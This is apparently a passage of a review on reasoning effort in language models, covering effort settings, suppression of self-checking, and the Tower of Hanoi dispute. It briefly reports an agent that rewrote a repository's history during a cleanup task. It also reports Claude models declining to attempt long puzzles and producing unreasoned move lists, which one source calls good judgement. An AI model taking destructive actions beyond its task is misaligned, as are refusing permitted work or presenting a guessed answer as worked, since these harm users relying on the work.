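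The researchers suggest starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only when a checker rejects the result. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% at fixed maximum effort to 84.3% and cut the cost by 30.5%. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because it gets a second try after every failure, while the fixed setting gets only one try. The method also relies on the benchmark's own checker, a form of external feedback that many users don't have.

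### Two models that grade proofs

More reasoning may not improve a model's results when it already reasons enough. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) had models grade solutions to olympiad problems as pass or fail, using a reference solution, and compared their decisions with those of human experts. At its default setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof and agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs. At high effort it wrote about 10,400 tokens per proof, and agreement was again 84.0%. Ten decisions changed, five for the better and five for the worse, and the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

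OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B went from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at extra high. Grayzel concludes that the value of effort depends on the model. That may be true, but Gemini's lower setting already included a good deal of reasoning, while GPT-OSS-120B started from almost none. Running Gemini at minimal effort would show whether the models really differ or both stop improving after a few thousand tokens.

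The percentages also look more impressive than they are, because the experts failed most of the proofs. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them 71.5% of the time on Gemini's sample. GPT-OSS-120B was scored on a different sample, where the same judge would have agreed about 68.5% of the time, based on the benchmark's totals. GPT-OSS-120B beat that baseline by only about 3.5 points at minimal effort, which is roughly one standard error, and by 15.5 points at extra high effort.

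### When more reasoning lowers the score

Inverse scaling means that a model does worse as it gets more of something that usually helps, such as size or computation. Reports of it in reasoning are common, but they cover several different effects.

Pushing a model to reason past the point where it would have stopped can lower its accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems by repeatedly telling them to wait and think more. Accuracy could fall as the reasoning trace grew, whereas spending the same budget on separate shorter traces and choosing between their answers kept accuracy steady or raised it. With 16,000 tokens, this gave about 22% more accuracy than a single extended trace. Because the tests forced models to continue, the harm may not carry over to a model at high effort, which has learned to write long traces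 and stops on its own.

Evidence about effort settings is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite a finding from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI agents, that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs. But in their own results on Terminal-Bench and the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, raising effort from the lowest level with reasoning to the highest increased the score in 11 of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that higher effort generally helped in a test of models controlling a robot, although medium effort beat high.

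An agent that does more has more chances to break something. In one Terminal-Bench task about cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history. This deleted a record that the task's checker required, so the run failed. The lower-effort run left the record alone and passed. One pair of runs can't show how often this happens.

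Time and cost limits can also lower scores at high effort. Sun and colleagues kept Terminal-Bench's time limits the same at every effort level, and on SWE-Bench Pro they counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure. High-effort runs tend to be slower and more expensive, so they are more likely to exceed these limits. Some of the losses at high effort may therefore come from unfinished or over-budget runs rather than bad reasoning.

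Jiang and Zhai's (2026) study of GPT-5.4, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gives a clearer example because no answers were truncated. They used shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" to describe people standing in a line, then asked whether one person was in front of another. Each puzzle also had a reworded version, in which some sentences had the form "Bob is behind Amy" instead.

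With up to 1,024 people, effort helped as one would expect. Accuracy on the original wording rose from 77.1% with no reasoning to 97.7% at low effort and 99.9% at high. With 2,048 people, the pattern broke down:

| Effort | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% |

Half the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so guessing would score 50%. On the reworded puzzles, the model scored 14.5 points lower with reasoning on at low effort than with reasoning off, a drop too large to be explained by chance with 200 puzzles. The paper's figures on agreement between the two versions imply that at low effort the model gave the same answer, either "yes" or "no", about nine times in ten. It seems to have relied more on a default answer than on working the puzzles out.

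The cause of the failures is less clear. The question always concerned the two people at the ends of the line, and each appears in only one sentence, so a model can answer by finding that sentence without following the whole chain. The failures may come from searching a very long text rather than from a limit on logical steps. Jiang and Zhai also presented the longest puzzles somewhat differently from the others, so length may not be the only cause.

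### Accuracy among finished answers

Since GPT-5.4 finished every answer, a larger token budget would not have rescued it. Another model in the same study failed in the opposite way. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, had thinking turned on and a budget of 24,000 tokens. When it finished, it was almost never wrong, but it often didn't finish. If unfinished answers count as wrong, they lower the score just as lost requests did in Epoch AI's comparison of providers. Jiang and Zhai report the score over all runs and the accuracy among finished runs, and dividing the score by the accuracy gives the share that finished:

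| Version | Accuracy among finished runs | Share that finished | Score over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Reworded | 99.6% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

Rewording the puzzles made Qwen run out of tokens more often, but the answers it finished were still almost all correct. Its score of 79.1% alone could be misread as a sign of bad reasoning. A larger token budget or a model that reasons more briefly would fix the unfinished answers, whereas GPT-5.4's wrong answers on the longest puzzles call for better reasoning.

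Accuracy among finished runs can also mislead, because those runs are not a random sample and probably include more of the easy puzzles. These figures don't show how Qwen would have done on the unfinished runs with more tokens. Its score on the original wording would have been between 87.0%, if it had failed them all, and 100%, if it had solved them all. For the reworded puzzles, the range is 79.1% to 99.7%.

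The gap matters most when someone compares effort levels or models under one fixed token limit. At high effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the original wording, with no answers truncated. Qwen looks just as reliable if we count only its finished answers, but a user with the same 24,000-token limit would have got no answer from it about one time in eight.

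## Blocking the word "wait": experiments that remove self-checking

Effort settings simultaneously affect how many approaches a model tries, how fully it writes out each step and how often it checks its work. To measure the effect of checking alone, researchers have stopped models from writing the words that usually start a check, forced them to write more of those words, and adjusted the models' internal activations.

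### What a check looks like in a trace

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. Its trace might read: "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68. The total is 408." This recheck corrects an error. On another run the trace might read: "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408. Wait, let me check. 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, which makes 408. Yes." This recheck uses as many tokens as the original calculation and changes nothing. Both rechecks start with "Wait", so software that looks only for the word can't tell them apart.

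*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a recheck, which tests a result the model already has, from a rethink, in which the model drops its approach and tries another. "Wait" can introduce either, so blocking the word may stop a model from abandoning a failing approach as well as from rechecking its results.

### Self-correction in 2023 and since

Self-checking used to make models less accurate overall. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside information on whether they were right. GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one review cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%. The researchers also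 tried gentler review prompts on two other models, and none raised a score. They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right. The model could therefore never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA this way, but random guessing in place of self-correction would have brought its score to about 88%. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two different guesses among the remaining four would find the correct one half the time.

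Since then, developers have trained models like DeepSeek's R1 with rewards for correct final answers, and these models check their work before they give a final answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this checking in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every place where a trace reached a possible final answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

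More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and made a small improvement in accuracy, of 1.4 to 3.5 points. Huang and colleagues had found losses, but they used a different procedure, in which the 2023 models were asked to review their answers after they had finished.

The 2% figure understates how useful checking is. Most first answers are right, and rechecking those can only confirm them or make them wrong. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Its error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, so the reasoning after the first answer, which used about 30% of the tokens, had been removing about a fifth of the errors.

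Long and colleagues also used GPT-5 to label the steps in traces on four sets of mathematics problems and counted the rechecks of intermediate results. GPT-5 classified 85% to 95% of these rechecks as only confirming the result the model already had. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up a larger share of reflection on the easier sets, where they were less likely to be needed.

Reasoning training seems to have improved first answers more than checking. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that R1 went through. First answers became 4.6 and 7.7 points more accurate, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Both models had already learned from the traces of other reasoning models, so this comparison doesn't cover everything that has changed since 2023.

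Checks in the training data can still help. The researchers trained two ordinary models on traces cut off at either the first or the sixth candidate answer, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the traces with more checking scored about 4 points higher, almost entirely because their first answers were better.

### Banning the words

The simplest way to reduce checking is to ban the words that introduce it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, June 2025) presents a method for this called NoWait. To choose the words, the researchers ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on AIME 2025, split the traces at blank lines and collected the most frequent reflection words. Their list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", but also everyday words such as "but",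 "now", "other" and "any".

They then searched each model's vocabulary for every token containing one of these words, including "Wait" and "WAIT". They manually removed false matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

The ban itself works while the model is writing. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and at the standard temperature of 1 the chance of picking token i is

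pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

NoWait replaces the score of every banned token with a large negative number, so the chance of picking one falls to almost zero. The model itself stays the same and continues with other wording.

These are the scores without and with the ban, in percent, and the change in length on AIME 2025:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
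| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | −31% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 | −15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 | −32% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 | −38% |
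| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 | −40% |

For the first three models, the ban saved tokens with little or no loss of accuracy on mathematics. Their AIME scores changed by at most 3.4 points, or about one question in 30. The other five lost between 9 and 17 points on AIME 2025. Chance could explain much of a single drop of that size on 30 questions, but all five also scored lower on AIME 2024.

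Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, while the smaller Qwen3 models were trained to imitate the output of stronger ones, a method called distillation. The distilled models may therefore depend more on the familiar form of a reasoning trace, including its "waits". Phi-4 Reasoning Plus supports this explanation. It has only 14 billion parameters, about as many as Qwen3-14B, but it also went through reinforcement learning and still performed well with "wait" blocked.

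The size of the drops is less certain. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B started well above Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, though smaller models in the same family would normally score lower. Qwen3-8B started at 74.6% in this experiment, while Kang and colleagues measured 70.8% on the same test and Long and colleagues measured 67.7%. The high starting scores probably make the losses look larger than they are.

Outside mathematics, the larger models also lost accuracy. Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1% on GPQA-Diamond. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about pictures, lost an average of 3.4 points across four benchmarks while its traces became about half as long. Qwen3-4B's reported rise from 53.5% to 76.3% on GPQA-Diamond is hard to believe, because 76.3% is far above the score of every other Qwen3 model, with or without the ban.

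The researchers also tried skipping the reasoning trace, using the method of Ma and colleagues. Qwen3-32B then scored 20.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.4% under the ban. A trace without "wait" evidently still provides most of the benefit of reasoning.

### Checking in other words

Some of that remaining work is checking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that NoWait doesn't prevent reflection, and they show a trace in which Qwen3-32B solves two equations under the ban. The model still rejected an impossible solution and substituted its final values into both equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

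The ban also covers only English words. In a trace about a pendulum, the vision model QvQ-72B-Preview wrote the Chinese word for "any" and the Spanish word for "other" in English sentences where the English words were banned. These two words don't start checks, but a model could replace "wait" in the same way. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a study of overthinking, counts five Chinese expressions as signs of reflection, alongside "Wait" and "But".

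When Long and colleagues inserted "No need to check" into a model's reasoning trace, the model sometimes started checking again straight away. They stopped the checking more often with a firmer sentence stating that the result needed no further checking and that the model would move on.

NoWait's scores therefore measure how well a model performs when it checks itself less often and in words it doesn't normally use. Wang and colleagues give examples of the remaining checks from individual traces, but these don't show how many checks remained.

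### Dropping only some of the checks

Since most checks change nothing, a better method would remove those and keep the rest. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that reflections that merely affirm earlier work usually start with a word of lower probability than other reflections do. They therefore blocked "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the model can write a "wait" that has a probability of 0.9 but not one that has 0.4.

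With the best threshold for each of five models, traces became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.7 points. The researchers picked these thresholds after seeing the results, which makes the method look a little better than it is. At the highest threshold, 0.9, all five models lost 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy, probably because the filter began to remove useful checks.

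Long and colleagues used past experience instead of probability. Their method decides as follows:

1. Beforehand, the researchers collect the model's traces on older competition problems. GPT-5 finds the rechecks and labels each one by whether it corrected anything. This gives a pool of about 10,000 examples.
2. While the model works on a new problem, a small classifier watches for sentences that start a recheck.
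3. When it finds one, a search program takes the text just before it and retrieves the 30 most similar examples from the pool.
4. If more than 80% of those examples (at least 25 of the 30) corrected nothing, the software inserts the sentence telling the model to move on. Otherwise the recheck goes ahead.

The researchers compared this with suppressing every recheck the classifier found. These are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with the change in trace length in brackets:

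| Model | Normal | All rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% (−11.4%) | 81.4% (−8.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% (−11.0%) | 65.8% (−7.8%) |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% (−12.7%) | 83.5% (−8.9%) |

Suppressing all rechecks lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Selective suppression kept at least 70% of the savings and did not lower the average score across the three models, although the DeepSeek model lost 0.9 points. The other two models' half-point gains are probably noise, since QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points on one 30-question AIME set and lost 2.9 on the other. The paper's headline saving of up to 20.3% comes from suppressing all rechecks on MATH-500. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.

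It isn't clear how much the pool of examples contributes. Selective suppression removes fewer checks, so it would probably do less damage even if it chose them at random, and the main comparison doesn't test random selection. About 30% of the rechecks in the pool are useful, compared with 5% to 15% in the researchers' survey, so the share of useless checks seems to depend on the problems or on the labelling.

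### Making the model write "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did the opposite of NoWait by adding the word "Wait" to a model's reasoning. They trained an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Whenever the model was about to end its trace, their software could block the end marker and add "Wait" to make it continue. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

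Forced continuation raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. Each score comes from a single run and has a standard error of about 9 points. The gain levelled off after six added "Waits", and preventing the model from ending its reasoning too often could send it into repetitive loops. In a comparison of different words, the model solved one more AIME question with "Wait" added twice than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing added.

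Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the method on s1 and four other models. Most answers stayed the same after an added "Wait", but a few switched back and forth. One model first answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait" and returned to the wrong answer after the next, so without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop adding "Wait". DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model repeated its previous answer about 98% of the time, and its score stayed at 77.8%. Adding "Wait" is similar to the 2023 procedure of asking a model to look at its answer again, which lowered accuracy, but it did not lower this model's score.

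Forced continuation may help even less when a model has learned to keep its reasoning short. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a test on a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a reasoning budget of about 4,000 tokens. Adding "Wait" made the model use more tokens without restoring the benefit of longer reasoning.

### Turning reflection up and down inside the network

Researchers can also leave the vocabulary alone and change the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each token. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, recorded activations at the start of reflective steps and of other steps, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction d in the space of activations. During a run, they changed the activations z at the start of each step to

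z′ = z + λd

A negative λ makes reflection less likely and a positive λ makes it more likely. These are accuracies on MATH-500 over ten runs, with the change in tokens in brackets:

| Model | Turned down (λ = −0.96) | Normal | Turned up (λ = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.1% (−32%) | 86.0% | 86.9% (+50%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 89.2% (−32%) | 91.4% | 91.9% (+75%) |
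| QwQ-32B | 92.7% (−21%) | 93.1% | 93.1% (+33%) |

The pattern resembles NoWait's, with QwQ-32B barely affected and the distilled models losing more. Yan and colleagues also found that, among distilled models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters from one family, reducing reflection harmed the larger ones less. Size therefore seems to matter as well as the type of training. Increasing reflection used many more tokens but improved accuracy only slightly. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that suppressing reflection lowered accuracy more than encouraging it raised it.

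The internal signal also affects which words the model writes. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026), steering certain layers towards deeper thinking made traces longer and reflection words more likely, while steering them the other way had the opposite effect. If the tendency to reflect exists before the model picks a word, banning "wait" may leave much of that tendency in place, which would explain why checks reappear in other forms.

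Changing activations to reduce reflection can also damage reasoning that has nothing to do with checking, because the direction for reflection overlaps with the activity of reasoning in general. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, removed part of this overlap before intervening. On MATH-500, Qwen3-30B-A3B then used 21.8% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 0.1 points. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 1.2. In a single-run test on GPQA-Diamond without the separation step, the model used 43.4% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%.

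### Reading a score obtained with checking suppressed

If a model passes a test under one of these interventions, it can do the task without the blocked words or steps, though perhaps not without any checking. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed a mistake it would normally have caught, or the intervention may have disrupted its writing, as a ban on "but" and "any" easily could. Banning equally common words that have nothing to do with checking would help to tell these explanations apart. Either way, the failure is weak evidence about the ordinary product, which can check its work.

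Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most of it from mathematics problems. An agent that edits files or sends messages may need self-checking more, because a mistake early in a long task can spoil every later step.

A small loss of accuracy can also be a large relative increase in errors. When Long and colleagues suppressed all of QwQ-32B's rechecks on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.6%, so the error rate rose by almost half, from 3.0% to 4.4%. With 500 questions, the true increase could be much smaller or larger, and its size would matter to a company that runs the model thousands of times a day.

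## Tower of Hanoi: output limits, refusals to continue and error checking

In the Tower of Hanoi, a single mistake can ruin a solution hundreds of moves long. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player first moves the top n − 1 disks out of the way, then moves the largest disk, then moves the other n − 1 back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

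T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,048,575 with twenty. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution without changing the rules, which makes the puzzle useful for testing how long a model can go without a mistake. In June 2025 it became central to an argument about whether language models can reason.

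### Apple's four puzzles

The argument started with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a single row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

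The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. These models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed no tools, so a model had to list every move itself instead of writing and running a program. Software then checked the moves in order, accepting solutions longer than necessary but failing any list with an illegal move.

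On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1, for example, solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none of the nine-disk ones.

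As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote longer reasoning traces, but near the point where scores collapsed the traces became shorter, although most were far below the token limit. When the researchers put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, scores still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with an algorithm for Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current models may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

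### Solutions too long to write out

Critics quickly pointed out that some of the solutions didn't fit in the space allowed. Zvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, collected many of these early objections, including an estimate from someone who had rerun the test that each move takes about ten tokens in the required format. For 13 disks, the list alone therefore needs

8,191 × 10 = 81,910 tokens

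Writing out the solution for 13 disks takes more than the 64,000 tokens available, even before any reasoning. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which leaves about 23,000 for reasoning. A score of zero on 13 or more disks is therefore not evidence about a model's reasoning, and Apple removed those sizes from a revised version of the paper.

Models may also give up on a list that would fit within the output limit. Lawrence Chan, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, repeated part of the experiment for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote out a wrong list without reasoning about the moves. In Anthropic's chat app, Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. Chan suggests that this explains the shorter traces, and sees it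 as good judgement rather than a limit on reasoning. This explanation is plausible for Claude, but the traces shrank most for o3-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI doesn't show, so outsiders can't check whether the same thing happened there.

Apple's main reply is that the failures start too early for the output limit to be the cause. An eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, so the output budget had room for 25 copies. The models also tended to make their first illegal move long before the end of the list, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, attempting a seven-disk puzzle without a reasoning trace. Its first 22 moves were correct. On move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, and it continued with invalid moves until move 63, when it reported the puzzle solved, although seven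 disks require at least 127 moves.

Outright refusals probably don't explain Apple's zeros either. Apple kept only answers in the requested format, so it presumably left out any answer with no list of moves. It would have kept a list that a model wrote without working through the moves, and counted it as a failure. Chan's observation could therefore explain many of the failures with nine disks or more, but it doesn't explain those with seven or eight.

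### The rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known rebuttal was a short comment by Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Claude Opus wrote most of it and was originally listed as its first author. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later described the comment as a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's explanation that readers had been unable to tell "obvious satire" from serious papers. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took the episode as evidence that Apple's opponents had no good answer. But some of the comment's arguments are still sound.

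Its first version got the output limit wrong because it assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again after every move. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a 64,000-token limit would be reached at six or seven disks, very close to where scores collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and acknowledges that most models' scores collapsed well before it. Lawsen then argues that the models stopped early rather than running out of tokens, which fits Chan's transcripts but doesn't explain the illegal moves on smaller puzzles.

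Lawsen's comment is right that some River Crossing puzzles are impossible. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot get across. Apple's paper gives a capacity of three for its larger puzzles, although a reader of Chan's post noticed wording in the appendix that could mean the researchers used a bigger boat for six or more pairs. Apple has since dropped puzzles that large. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The comment also claims that models scored zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible, but it gives no transcripts to support this.

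Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than list the moves. Their accuracy was very high, though there were too few trials to give a precise figure, and the answers took under 5,000 tokens. Apple tested whether models could carry out the procedure move by move. Writing the program shows only that they knew the procedure, which was not seriously in doubt, since the standard program is probably in their training data.

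In a smaller criticism, Lawsen quotes a Blocks World prompt that asks for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution, although Apple's software accepted both. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest. The criticism seems fair, but Lawsen doesn't measure how much the wording affected the scores.

### A few moves at a time

A better way to test the output-limit explanation is to remove the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves per request. Each new request started from the resulting position, and they continued until the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

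In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. They did worse, and began to struggle with only four disks. Most of these runs contained no illegal moves, but the copies moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

These results are strong evidence that the output limit did not cause the collapse at eight disks, but weaker evidence about what did. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used Apple's prompts with small changes, and those prompts give the rules but no strategy. At each new request, the model therefore had to work out where the disks should go next from a half-finished position. A solution also still failed if any one request went wrong.

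When tested only on solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but the method is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The model also had little trouble with a boat for two, which presumably includes the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested failed. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, since the model could write nearly 200 crossings that follow a simple pattern but not the 255 moves of an eight-disk tower.

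Familiarity with a puzzle may also affect results. Chan found that Claude models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt used one of its usual names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", instead of describing actors and agents. Sometimes the models gave a correct answer without reaching it in their reasoning, which suggests that they had memorised it.

Greenblatt predicted in June 2025 that models Apple hadn't tested, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, would probably solve most of the puzzles that fit within the output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't do that on the Tower of Hanoi, where it failed at eight disks. But it is also a 2025 model, so its failure is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would do on Apple's test.

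### How small errors add up

Even a very accurate model will eventually fail if the list is long enough. As with repeated tries at the car wash question, the chances for the separate moves multiply if mistakes are independent. For 15 disks and an accuracy of 99.99% per move, the chance of a perfect list is

0.9999³²⁷⁶⁷ ≈ 0.04

The model would make one mistake in 10,000 moves and still fail the puzzle 96% of the time. The same calculation gives these chances of a perfect solution:

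| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong would solve most five-disk puzzles but almost none with nine disks. On a chart this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the error rate per move is the same. R1's 18.2% on eight disks corresponds to an average accuracy of about 99.3% per move.

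Zvi quotes Colin Fraser, who sided with Apple, as arguing that anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that can't solve it can't reliably carry out such a sequence. Zvi replied that failing to do something in one test doesn't show an inability to do it in general. The table suggests a more specific answer, which is that what counts as "reliably" depends on the number of steps, since 99.9% accuracy per step is enough for five disks but far too low for thirteen.

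Apple tested whether randomness caused the collapse by running R1 at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. The model then collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine, so random sampling isn't the main cause. But a model's most likely next move can also be wrong, so this experiment doesn't rule out the build-up of small errors.

A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, though. If models erred about once in 45 moves, as the first mistakes on eight disks suggest, they would solve the five-disk puzzle only half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got past move 100 with ten disks, yet failed before move 50 with twelve. Its accuracy per move evidently depended on the size of the puzzle. This fits Chan's observation that it worked through the moves on small puzzles and wrote the list straight out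 on large ones.

### A million moves without a mistake

The table suggests that 20 disks should be hopeless. At 99.9% accuracy, a model would make about a thousand mistakes in 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, nevertheless got a perfect solution out of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a reasoning trace. They built a system called MAKER around it, which works as follows:

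1. Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. The software collects at least three valid replies and counts identical ones as votes. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
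4. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

Two simple rules solve the whole puzzle for an even number of disks. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the smallest disk moves to the next peg, or from the third peg back to the first. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The voting rule is more powerful than it looks. Take the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with each other, and let p be the chance that a single reply is right. The vote ends when one side is k votes ahead. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which right and wrong votes swap places and the wrong answer wins. The winning side has exactly k more votes than the other, so the first sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the right answer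 wins is therefore

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

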